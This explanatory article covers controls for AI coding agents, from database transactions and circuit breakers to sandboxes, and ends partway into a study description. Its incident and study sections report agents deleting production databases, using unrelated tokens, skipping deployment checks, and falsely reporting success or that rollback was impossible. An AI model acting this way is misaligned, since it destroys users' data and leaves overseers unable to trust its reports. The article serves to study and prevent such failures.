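# Supervision, rollback and monitoring of AI coding tools in production software engineering

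## Which controls do databases and distributed systems use, and where could an AI coding tool have the same?

AI coding tools use a language model to write, change and test software. Early versions completed the line a programmer was typing. Current ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, take a request in ordinary language and carry it out over many steps. They read files, edit code, run commands and, in some set-ups, reach the databases and servers that customers are using, so a mistake can do damage before anybody has read the code. Companies manage this risk with supervision (limits on what the tool may do, and approval or review of what it does), rollback (returning a system to an earlier recorded state) and monitoring of both the tool and the software it has changed.

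Most of these controls are older than language models. Banks and airlines had to handle half-finished updates, and companies whose websites run on many machines later had to keep one broken service from taking down the rest. They built transactions, sagas, circuit breakers and drift detection. Each control depends on something its environment must supply, so how well it works for AI coding tools depends on whether their environment supplies the same thing.

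### From a request to production

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it stops. The model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or start a program. The harness is the program around the model that runs its tool calls, applies permissions and keeps the record. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses. A tool call is one action the model requests, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), a file edit or a web request. The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of the tools, and the model returns either a message for the user or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The full sequence of messages, calls and results in one session is the agent's trajectory.

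Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to add a telephone number to the customer's account page. The agent makes calls that search for the page's code, read and edit the files, create a migration (a short script that will add a column to the customer table), and run the tests. One test fails, so the agent edits again and the tests pass. It then makes a commit in Git, the version-control program most developers use, which records a snapshot of the files and keeps the earlier ones. The agent sends the commit to the team's shared repository as a proposed change, and a colleague or another program reviews it. After the reviewer accepts it, a build server assembles the software and runs the full set of tests. The release system then runs the migration on the live database and puts the new version on the servers. The change is now in production, where customers use it.

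A control can sit at any of these points:

| Point on the path | What a control can do there |
|---|---|
| Request | Limit the files, passwords and tools with which the session starts |
| Before a tool call runs | Allow it, deny it, or ask an approver (a person or a model) |
| While a tool call runs | Confine it to certain files and networks, by means of a sandbox |
| After a tool call | Record the result, count failures, stop the agent |
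| Commit | Hold the changes in a separate copy and keep the old version |
| Review | Accept the change or send it back |
| Build | Reject a version that fails its tests |
| Release | Give the new version to a small share of traffic first, and withdraw it if errors rise |
| Production | Measure errors and compare the running system with its declared configuration |

If the developer's computer holds the password of the live database, a single shell command can bypass this path and immediately add the column or delete the whole database table. The command needs no commit, review, build or release, so only the controls listed at the top of the table can stop it.

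### Transactions

A bank's program has to move £100 from Alice's account, which holds £500, to Bob's, which holds £200. It must write two new balances, 400 for Alice and 300 for Bob. If the machine loses power after writing only the first, £100 is missing from the books, and rerunning the program will take another £100 from Alice. Databases prevent this with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect as a whole or not at all. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) traces the idea to contract law, where parties negotiate and then bind themselves by signing. The database equivalent of signing is the commit, which makes the changes final and is different from a commit in Git. A transaction that ends without a commit aborts, and none of its changes are kept.

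Gray gave the transaction three properties: atomicity, consistency and durability. Haerder and Reuter (1983), in *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery*, also named isolation and coined the acronym ACID for the four. For the transfer, these properties mean the following.

- Atomicity: both balances change, or neither does.
- Consistency: a committed transaction leaves the data within the rules that the database's designers have laid down, for instance that no balance falls below zero.
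- Isolation: no other program can see the moment at which Alice has £400 and Bob still has £200.
- Durability: once the database has reported the transfer as done, the new balances survive any later crash.

Databases isolate transactions from one another largely so that a transaction can be undone. If a loan program reads Bob's new balance of £300 and grants a loan based on it, and the transfer then aborts, the database would have to cancel the loan too, even though the loan may already be final. Haerder and Reuter use the established term "dirty data" for values read too early. Databases usually prevent such early reads by locking each record a transaction touches, so that other transactions that need the record wait until the first one finishes.

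A log makes rollback possible. Before the database overwrites Alice's balance, it writes a log entry to storage that survives a crash. The entry identifies the transaction and the record about to change, and gives the old value (500) and the new value (400). If the power then fails, the recovery program reads the log on restart, finds a transfer without a commit, and undoes the change by restoring Alice's balance to 500. If the log contains both changes and the commit, but Bob's new balance had not reached the disk, the program redoes the change by writing Bob's balance of 300 again. A second crash can interrupt the recovery itself, so Gray required that undo and redo be safe to run twice. A version number on each stored page shows whether the work still needs doing.

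These controls are meant for routine use. Haerder and Reuter expected 10 to 100 failed transactions a minute, several system crashes a week, and the loss of a disk once or twice a year. They wanted recovery from a failed transaction to take no longer than the transaction itself would have taken. Recovery from a crash was to take a few minutes, and recovery from a lost disk, which requires an older copy of the whole database, about an hour.

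Gray called an action "real" if it cannot be undone, such as a cash dispenser paying out money. His solution was to postpone such actions until the transaction commits. Until then, the database only records in its log that the machine should pay out £100. Each such instruction has a number, so that a restart after a crash does not make the machine pay twice.

A transaction therefore needs a complete record of old values, a way to hold back real actions, and, for consistency, a constraint that a program can check. Even with a complete log, the system can't detect an error that satisfies the constraint. If a clerk types £1,000 where the customer wrote £100, and Alice has the money, the transfer breaks no rule and commits. Haerder and Reuter treat every committed transaction as correct by definition, so the only way to correct a wrong one is to run another transaction that reverses its effect.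 Gray had earlier written that, with duplicated hardware, the main limits on reliability were operators' mistakes, about one a year, and errors in application programs, several a year.

A transaction would naturally wrap a group of the agent's tool calls, beginning before the first edit and committing when the tests pass. Some research systems for agents work similarly.

### Sagas

Transactions work well as long as they are short. In 1981, according to Gray, the largest airlines and banks had around 100 transactions active at any instant, each lasting a second or two. He contrasted these with a travel agency's bookings. A customer gives the agency her dates, and it books a flight, a car and a hotel room from separate companies. She then pays or cancels the trip, perhaps days later. To her this is a single transaction, but no airline will keep its records locked for days while an agency's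 customer decides. Holding locks that long also causes deadlocks, in which two transactions each wait forever for the other. Gray estimated that deadlocks grow with the fourth power of a transaction's size, so transactions twice as large would produce sixteen times as many.

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses the same problem, that long transactions hold on to parts of the database and delay short ones. It proposes splitting a long job into a sequence of ordinary transactions, called a saga, in which each transaction commits on its own and releases its locks. The database guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions make up for the completed steps. For example, if the flight and the car are booked but the hotel is full, the system cancels the car and the flight.

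The method has since moved from single databases to separate services that each keep their own data, as in Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern*. *Managing data consistency in a microservice architecture using Sagas* (2019) describes an example from a shop. The order service creates a pending order, and the customer service tries to reserve credit for it. If there is enough credit, the order service marks the order as approved. If not, it runs the compensating action and marks the order as rejected.

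Compensation reverses the effect of an operation, while rollback restores the earlier data, and the results differ once someone else has changed that data. Say a shop has 10 lamps in stock, and an order takes 3, leaving 7. A second customer then buys 2, leaving 5. If the first order fails and the system restores the old value of 10, the second sale disappears from the count. The system should compensate by adding 3, which gives 8. Gray pointed out that additions and subtractions give the same result in any order, and added that nobody knew how far this technique would generalise. Other operations may not be fully reversible. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* gives the example of a cancelled flight that does not bring a full refund.

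A saga needs a known inverse for every step, and someone who knows the business has to write it, since no general rule turns a booking into its cancellation. It also needs a durable record of which steps have finished and how to offset each one. Compensation can itself fail halfway, so Microsoft advises making each compensating step safe to repeat and having the system raise an alert when repeated attempts do not help. Gray's last resort was a compensating transaction that sends a human the message "Help, I can't handle this". Microsoft advises placing steps that have no inverse, such as a legally binding act, after all the critical checks have succeeded.

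An AI coding tool could keep such a record in its harness. The record would list each tool call that changes something outside the agent's own files, along with a call that would offset the change.

### Circuit breakers

Sagas and transactions deal with work that stops halfway. Circuit breakers were designed for a different failure, in which a working program goes down because it keeps waiting for one that has stopped responding. For example, a shop's website asks a payment service to charge a card, and the service doesn't answer. Each waiting request takes up memory and one of the limited number of threads the web server uses to handle requests. When all the threads are waiting, the whole site stops, including pages that have nothing to do with payment. Other programs that rely on the site may then stall too.

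The engineer Michael Nygard popularised the remedy, the circuit breaker, in his book *Release It!* and took its name from house wiring. O'Reilly's *Circuit Breaker*, a section of the book, recounts that people in newly electrified houses plugged too many appliances into one circuit, and the wires sometimes grew hot enough to start a fire. The software version is a component that sits between the caller and the service and counts failures. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes its three states. While the breaker is closed, calls pass through. When failures reach a threshold, it opens, and further calls return an error immediately without reaching the service. This saves the caller from waiting and reduces the load on a service that may be struggling. After an interval, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a trial call through. It closes if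 the call succeeds and otherwise opens for another interval.

*CircuitBreaker*, part of the Resilience4j library for Java programs, uses the failure rate over recent calls. To set a threshold of 5 failures in 10 calls, for example, a developer sets the window to 10 calls, the minimum number of calls to 10 and the failure rate threshold to 50%.

1. Calls 1 to 9 go through, and calls 3, 6, 7 and 9 fail. The breaker stays closed, since it computes no rate before the tenth call. It would have stayed closed even if all nine had failed.
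2. Call 10 fails. The rate is now 5 in 10, which meets the threshold, and the breaker opens.
3. For the next 60 seconds, the library's default, the breaker rejects every call.
4. It then becomes half-open and admits 10 trial calls, again the default. If 5 or more fail, it opens once more; if 4 or fewer fail, it closes.

The simple breaker in the 2014 essay also has a threshold of 5, but each successful call resets its counter to zero. On the same ten calls, it would never have counted past 2, so it would have stayed closed.

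A circuit breaker must be able to distinguish failed calls from successful ones. Explicit errors and timeouts are easy to count, and Resilience4j can count slow calls too. Some errors shouldn't count, though. A healthy payment service correctly declines some cards, and a breaker that opened after five declines would shut out customers who can pay. A breaker that counts only errors and delays also won't detect a service that quickly returns wrong answers. An open breaker prevents further calls but doesn't repair the service, and the caller needs a sensible fallback while it is open, such as queueing the payment for later.

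An AI coding tool could have a circuit breaker in its harness, between the model and the tools, where it could monitor each call and result. The breaker could block calls to one failing service or stop the agent after enough failures.

### Drift detection

The last of the older controls deals with drift, a gap that opens over time between a system's declared or tested state and its actual state. Drift often begins with a sensible repair. For example, during an outage, an engineer logs in to one of ten identical servers, opens a network port to investigate, fixes the problem and forgets to close the port. Nothing breaks at first, but months later a release works on nine servers and fails on the tenth, or an intruder finds the port.

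Engineers responded by writing the intended configuration in files, keeping those files under version control, and having a program compare them with the running system. Suppose a file declares three web servers that accept traffic on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web pages. The program queries the hosting provider, finds that one of the three servers also accepts traffic on port 22, the usual port for remote log-in, and reports the difference. Terraform, a widely used tool for this work, lists the changes that would make the running system match the files and normally waits for approval before making them. Kubernetes, which runs programs across groups of machines, corrects many differences continuously without waiting for approval.

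The comparison requires a complete, up-to-date declaration of the target state and a way to read the actual state. A difference alone does not show which of the two is wrong. The engineer may have opened the port by mistake, or may have closed one on purpose during an attack and not yet updated the file. Some differences are legitimate, as when a program adds servers on a busy day, and these fill the reports with false alarms unless the declaration allows for them.

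Automatic correction makes a bad declaration more damaging. Nygard (2018), in *Release It!, 2nd Edition*, describes an outage at the discussion site Reddit. Engineers were moving the system that supplied the configuration for the site's autoscaler, a program that starts and shuts down servers to match demand. During the move, the configuration management system restarted the autoscaler, which read an incomplete configuration and shut down nearly all of Reddit's machines.

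For an AI coding tool, the obvious place for drift detection is the live system, where it would catch changes that an agent made directly and never wrote into its configuration files. A team can also declare the harness's own configuration (the permission rules, list of tools, standing instructions and model version) in a file and compare it with what is in force on each developer's machine.

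## How do AI coding tools fail in production work?

The older controls react to failures that a program can recognise, such as a transaction without a commit, a call that times out, or an open port missing from the configuration file. A coding agent can do damage without producing any of these. For example, it may send a valid command to delete a database that the user never wanted deleted. The server carries out the command and reports success, and the agent goes on to its next step. The server cannot detect the mistake because it has no information about what the user wanted.

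### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a feature that lets a model approve tool calls in the user's place, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user authorised while working towards the user's goal, for example by using a password it came across or deleting something that was in the way. It may make an honest mistake about the blast radius (how much data and how many systems or users an action can harm), and treat a shared database as a test database. An attacker may redirect it by planting text in a file, web page or tool result, which is called prompt injection. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see misalignment cause such actions in practice, though it evaluates every model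 it releases for it. Anthropic was reporting on its own models, and a tool call alone would not show which goal a model was pursuing.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents. In one, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work in Git) from a remote server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. In a third, an agent attempted migrations on a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, although the deleted branches could equally count as an honest mistake. An outsider often can't tell the two causes apart, because the command looks the same either way.

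Anthropic also adapts five cases from the log, and most of them look like ordinary problem-solving. When a user asked for a clean-up of old branches, the agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster and tried to delete the job with the closest name, though it could have belonged to someone else. A third agent hit a log-in error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. A fourth tried again after its deployment failed a preliminary check, using an option that skips the check. In the fifth case, an agent prepared to post a script, possibly a confidential one, to an outside code-sharing service to get help with debugging.

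### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a tool that builds and hosts software from requests in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was using it in what NDTV describes as a 12-day experiment. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. On 18 July he posted on X that Replit's agent had deleted the entire database during the freeze. Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a reply that LatestLY reproduces that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which he said "should never be possible".

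The agent also gave Lemkin false information about the damage. By his account, it told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He then found that the rollback worked. The Stack quotes Replit documentation stating that a rollback covers database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, so the exact method is unclear. He suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or had no information about the recovery options, and the public record doesn't show which. A user who trusted the answer might have given up on data that could still be recovered.

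The agent's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence. In Lemkin's screenshots, as SFist (2025) reported, the agent wrote that it "panicked" and disregarded a directive to show all proposed changes before making them. Masad's reply supports part of this, since he acknowledged the complaint about the code freeze, but nothing supports the word "panicked". When asked to explain an earlier action, a language model generates a plausible explanation from the conversation, which may have little to do with what produced the action. Lemkin's posts are the source of the further charge that the agent had created fake data and fake reports to cover up bugs.

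Replit responded by starting to separate development databases from production ones automatically. It also announced a mode in which the agent can only plan.

### Amazon Web Services, December 2025

The parties agree on less about an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes in mid-December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper of at least two production outages in which engineers had let the AI work without intervening. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes the employee as calling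 the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon responded the next day and blamed a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions attached to a user or program. It said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for analysing cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. Amazon added that Kiro by default requests authorisation before acting, but that the employee had "broader permissions than expected".

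The two accounts of the mechanism are compatible. Amazon has not denied in its statements that Kiro carried out the deletion, and the newspaper's story could be true even if the permissions were wrong. An overly broad role explains why the deletion could go through, but not why the agent issued a command to delete a live environment. Amazon is right that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same damage with the same role. But a conventional script deletes what its programmer told it to delete, whereas an agent composes the command during the task. The length of the interruption, which Amazon calls brief, and whether a second one occurred remain in dispute.

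In March 2026 a similar argument followed outages in Amazon's retail business. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported that a briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents", and that Amazon introduced a rule requiring senior engineers to sign off on such changes. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it, Fortune (2026) reported. CNBC reported that the reference to AI disappeared from the note before the meeting.

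### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and another company, Railway, hosted the database. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, give compatible accounts of what happened.

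1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch, a log-in detail that did not match what the system expected.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage on which a database keeps its files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token (a string that serves programs as a password) and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains.
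4. It sent a single delete request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs control the service. The API accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production data. PocketOS lost access to the database and to the backups of the volume. Crane puts the time at nine seconds.

Only Crane reports the mismatch, the unrelated file and the token's purpose. Railway confirms that the agent, while trying to fix something else, found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume.

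Crane later asked the agent why it had done this, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. This explanation has the same weakness as the Replit agent's "panicked". If it is accurate, the incident combines overeagerness with an honest mistake about what the deletion would affect; the tool calls alone show only the overeagerness. The agent also quoted a standing instruction never to run destructive Git commands unless the user explicitly requests them. The deletion was a web request, not a Git command, so it violated the intent of the instruction but not its wording.

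The two companies disagree about whether Railway let customers limit what a token can do. Crane wrote that it did not, and that every token therefore gave full control. Abdelwahab answered that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that the token involved had access to the whole account. He conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

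Press reports also differ on the date and the damage, though the companies' accounts resolve most of the differences. Crane dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April, as does the AI Incident Database, a public register. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. The widely repeated "30-hour outage" seems to derive from Crane's remark that, more than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. By then he had restored a three-month-old backup, and his customers were working again with large gaps in their data. Earlier on Saturday, rental firms had people arriving to collect cars and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

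OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports "significant data loss", which was real at that point but temporary. Crane had written that Railway stored the backups on the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab replied that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps further copies at another site. On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all of it back.

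### What happens in ordinary sessions

Press reports of incidents aren't enough to calculate how often AI coding tools fail, because they don't include how often the tools are used. To estimate failure rates, researchers have either read the logs of ordinary sessions or run agents on tasks designed to test them.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public repositories between September 2024 and April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each session and picked out episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass rejected almost half of the 29,896 candidates for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. The paper calls these episodes "misalignment", but it uses the word much more broadly than Anthropic does, so "breakdown" is less likely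 to mislead.

Agents violated an explicit constraint in 38.33% of breakdowns, making this the most common type. In one case, the developer wanted a minimal change to let one database column hold empty values, and the agent turned it into a full migration. In 22.58% of breakdowns, the agent misreported its own work, for example by claiming a test or deployment had succeeded when the developer's next message showed it had not. Agents went beyond the request on their own initiative in 10.20% of breakdowns, or about eight episodes per hundred sessions.

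Lasting damage was rare. In 90.50% of breakdowns the developer lost only effort or trust, and in 8.44% the damage was easy to reverse. In 11 breakdowns agents did damage that was hard to reverse, for example by finalising a release without confirmation, or by rewriting Git history and deleting uncommitted work. Five of those 11 breakdowns affected systems outside the project.

Developers limited much of the damage themselves. Only 9.33% of breakdown logs show how the problem ended, but in 91.49% of those the agent fixed it after the developer objected, and in 2.99% the agent corrected itself unprompted. Developers provide less protection when they delegate more. They tend to hand over larger tasks in command-line sessions, where 49.49% of breakdowns involved a violated constraint, compared with 32.26% in code editors. Breakdowns became less frequent per user message between February 2025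 and April 2026, but violated constraints and false reports made up a growing share of them.

The severity figures are the least reliable part of the study, since the model's labels matched the experts' in only 64% of a sample. The method also misses any damage the developer did not mention in the conversation, including damage discovered after the session. The logs come from developers who chose to publish them, so they underrepresent the private projects and company systems where an agent is most likely to encounter a production database.

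### Unrequested actions in controlled tests

Experiments can catch actions that no developer noticed, but few have looked for overeager actions. A survey of research on securing coding agents, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), lists a single paper in this category. In that paper, *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues built 500 harmless tasks, each containing things the agent had no permission to touch. In one task, the agent has to tidy a folder of five files. Two are project files, two are rubbish, and the fifth is an old settings file that holds the only copy of the passwords for a production system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

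The researchers included a task only if an agent could finish it without setting off any of its traps and a scripted cautious agent set off fewer of them than a scripted reckless one. They recorded shell commands, the harness's own file operations, and the state of the files before and after each run, and used fixed rules to determine whether the agent had overstepped. Over about 7,500 runs with four products and six models, the average rate of overstepping was 10.8%.

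The choice of product affected how often agents overstepped more than the choice of model did. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Google's Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness that stops to ask before continuing. Agents completed 74.8% of tasks in OpenHands and 69.9% in Claude Code, so the lower rate in OpenHands was not due to agents doing less work.

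Wording also mattered, though the size of its effect is uncertain. On 76 pairs of tasks, the researchers removed a paragraph stating what the user had consented to and left everything else unchanged. In Claude Code, the rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The survey repeats this result without mentioning that the model was GLM-4.6, not one of Anthropic's. With Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. But when the researchers also varied the files, phrasing and distractions, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

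These rates come from agents running with permission prompts switched off, so they measure what an agent attempts when nobody can refuse. They probably overstate even that somewhat. In a check of 50 runs, about a quarter of those the rules flagged were false alarms. All the false alarms came from one type of task, which was among the most frequent sources of violations for most combinations of product and model. A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), reports overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. It generated its scenarios adaptively to elicit the behaviour, so the figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary work provokes it.

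### Vague instructions

Abdelwahab wrote after the PocketOS incident that agents have no real sense of blast radius. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar claim in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 kinds of operational task, such as deleting a stale branch or rolling back a release, for a total of 2,208. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named the target, and whether the action affected a contained system or a shared or production one. The environment and the correct action stayed the same. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong object or gone further than necessary.

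Across five combinations of harness and model, agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract gives 55.8% to 67.8%, which counts only the runs in which the agent acted. How precisely the instruction identified the target mattered most. When it named a unique target, the agent did the right thing and no more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", it did so in only 8.6% of those runs and changed the wrong object in 75.1%.

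The possible damage had little effect on whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction pointed to a contained system and in 64.0% when it pointed to a shared or production one. They overstepped most often on shared infrastructure, where a setting can affect more than the object the user named. They went too far in 77.2% of runs there, compared with 14.4% for tasks such as closing an issue in a project tracker.

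Both the model and the harness affected how often an agent asked for clarification. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, another harness. The researchers suspect that the Codex harness makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit way to do it.

None of the runs used confirmation prompts, two of the three models were small, and the heavier services were simulated. The researchers call their rates a lower bound, but human approval and knowledge of the organisation would more likely lower them. Most prompts were deliberately vague, so the useful results are the differences between conditions, especially that naming the target helps and a warning about production does not.

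### What each failure leaves behind

Monitors and approvers can react only to what they can observe. The table shows what they can observe for each type of failure, starting with the easiest to detect. The percentages are shares of the breakdowns in real sessions, and one breakdown can belong to several types.

| Failure | Share in Tang and colleagues | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed command or wrong path | 2.87% | Usually an immediate error message, which the agent can often act on |
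| Faulty code | 17.82% | A failed test or a crash if a test covers the fault; otherwise nothing until someone uses the feature |
| Wrong diagnosis of a technical problem | 11.56% | The repair runs without error, but the original fault persists |
| Misread request | 26.95% | None for a program, since the code may work and pass its tests; the user notices on seeing the result |
| Violated constraint | 38.33% | None, unless someone has turned the constraint into a rule that a program can check |
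| Overeager action | 10.20% | A success message; the log shows a valid command sent with a valid password |
| Wrong target or misjudged blast radius | Not counted separately | A success message for the agent; errors or missing data appear in another system, perhaps later |
| False report of success | 22.58% | A misleading signal; only a check that does not rely on the agent's report exposes it |
| Prompt injection | Not counted | No error; the planted text is in something the agent read, and the resulting tool call may look normal |
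| Misaligned model | Not counted | No dependable signal; a harmful action may look the same as an overeager one |

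## What can sandboxes and permissions prevent?

Sandboxes and permissions limit what an agent can reach, so they work without any information about what the user wanted. A command with no network connection can't delete a remote database, whether the agent was overeager, misjudged its target or was following planted text. For the same reason, these limits block harmless work outside the boundary and allow harmful work inside it.

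### How Codex confines an agent

A sandbox is a boundary enforced by the operating system or by a container, which is an isolated environment with its own files. Every program must go through the operating system to open a file or make a network connection, so the operating system can block either action. Codex runs the agent's shell commands under such restrictions, and any program those commands start inherits them. If the agent writes a script that tries to change a file in the user's home folder, the change is blocked regardless of the script's code.

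On a developer's own computer, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has these defaults:

- Commands can write only to the workspace, which is normally the project's folder, and to temporary folders.
- Inside the workspace, the folders `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` are read-only, along with everything in them.
- Network access is off.
- Codex asks for approval before it edits a file outside the workspace or runs a command that needs the network.

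The `.git` folder holds the project's history and the scripts that Git runs automatically, and `.codex` holds settings for Codex. An agent that could write to these folders might destroy the history or loosen its own limits for a later session.

On a Mac, Codex uses Seatbelt, a sandbox built into the operating system. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, which restricts the files a command can see, and seccomp, which blocks selected requests to the operating system. Codex has a separate sandbox for Windows. If the project folder isn't under version control, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode, presumably because there would be no earlier version to return to.

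Many tasks need network access, for instance to download a software library. A developer can turn it on with one setting, but that setting alone gives commands unrestricted access to the internet. To limit commands to listed domains, the developer must also turn on a proxy, a program that relays and filters traffic. If one entry allows a domain and another denies it, the proxy blocks that domain. The proxy also blocks addresses on the local network by default. An allowed domain name can lead to a private address, and OpenAI warns that its check for this reduces the risk but does not remove it.

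Codex cloud, the version that runs on OpenAI's machines, puts each task in a container and works in two phases. The set-up phase has network access and any passwords the user has configured, so it can install what the project needs. Codex then removes the passwords and starts the agent, by default without internet access.

The local defaults restrict writing more than reading. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta, in which a named profile marks each path as readable, writable or denied. Its main example makes the workspace writable but denies every `.env` file, where projects often keep passwords. Neither system protects a project's ordinary files from an agent allowed to edit them. The defaults would not have stopped the agent that deleted the only copy of some production passwords while tidying a folder, because it would have been working inside the workspace.

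### How Claude Code's sandbox differs

Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap too, and it allows writing only to the project's folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. It is off by default, and it runs on Windows only inside a Linux subsystem. According to Anthropic, it covers only shell commands. The harness's own tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages run outside it. Hooks (scripts that the harness runs at set moments) and local MCP servers (programs that supply the agent with extra tools) also run outside it.

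Blocking sandboxed commands from reading a file does not stop Claude Code's built-in Read tool from opening it, so the user needs a separate permission rule for that tool. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or in Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

Two other defaults let commands run outside the sandbox so that work can continue. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a Linux package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless configured to exit instead. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. Depending on the session's mode, a person, a model or nobody reviews the request. If an existing rule allows the command, the retry runs without a prompt. A strict mode turns off these retries.

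Sandboxing can also reduce how often developers have to approve commands. In the mode Anthropic calls auto-allow, most sandboxed commands run without a permission prompt because the operating system already limits the harm they can do.

### Four strengths of control

Suppose a team does not want its agent to send code to the shared repository. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, distinguishes an instruction, a permission rule, a sandbox and a policy that the user cannot unset. The team could use any of them:

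- An instruction is a line in a file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the harness adds to the model's input. The model will usually follow it, but nothing stops the command if it doesn't.
- A permission rule makes the harness refuse any command that begins with `git push`. The harness compares the text of each proposed command with the rule before running it.
- A sandbox leaves the command without a connection to the repository's server. The attempt then fails whichever program makes it.
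- An administrator's policy fixes the rule or the sandbox setting, so that the developer can't remove it.

Permission rules can have effects their writers did not expect. Claude Code checks rules that deny first, then rules that ask, then rules that allow, and applies the first match. A rule that denies all uses of `aws`, the command-line tool for Amazon's cloud, therefore also blocks `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files, even if a more specific rule allows it. Lists of forbidden commands miss other commands with the same effect. In 2026, agents under test or in training went outside the boundaries their developers had intended.

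An administrator's policy provides protection only through the settings it imposes. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which they can. Changes to the defaults last only until Codex next starts. If a user's setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex falls back to a compatible value and notifies the user.

OpenAI (2026) describes how its own staff use Codex. The company permits only the read-only and workspace modes, so no employee can choose to run without a sandbox. Its network policy allows expected domains, blocks pastebin.com, a public site for sharing text, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. This policy would have stopped or delayed the agent in Anthropic's log that was about to post a script to an outside code-sharing service. OpenAI also lets some harmless commands, such as those that only list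 proposed code changes, run outside the sandbox without approval.

In Claude Code, an administrator can likewise require the sandbox, and the harness then ignores any settings in a project's files that would loosen it. Soldani's handbook is a guide to the documentation, which one author checked with the help of AI tools, so its ranking is a useful classification rather than a measurement.

### A rules file and a gate

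In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026), an independent researcher, tried to measure how an instruction compares with an enforced limit. Dhuri published the hypotheses and analysis code before the main run. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model worked on small web applications. The tools were given a 278-word rules file, a neutral file of about the same length, or no file.

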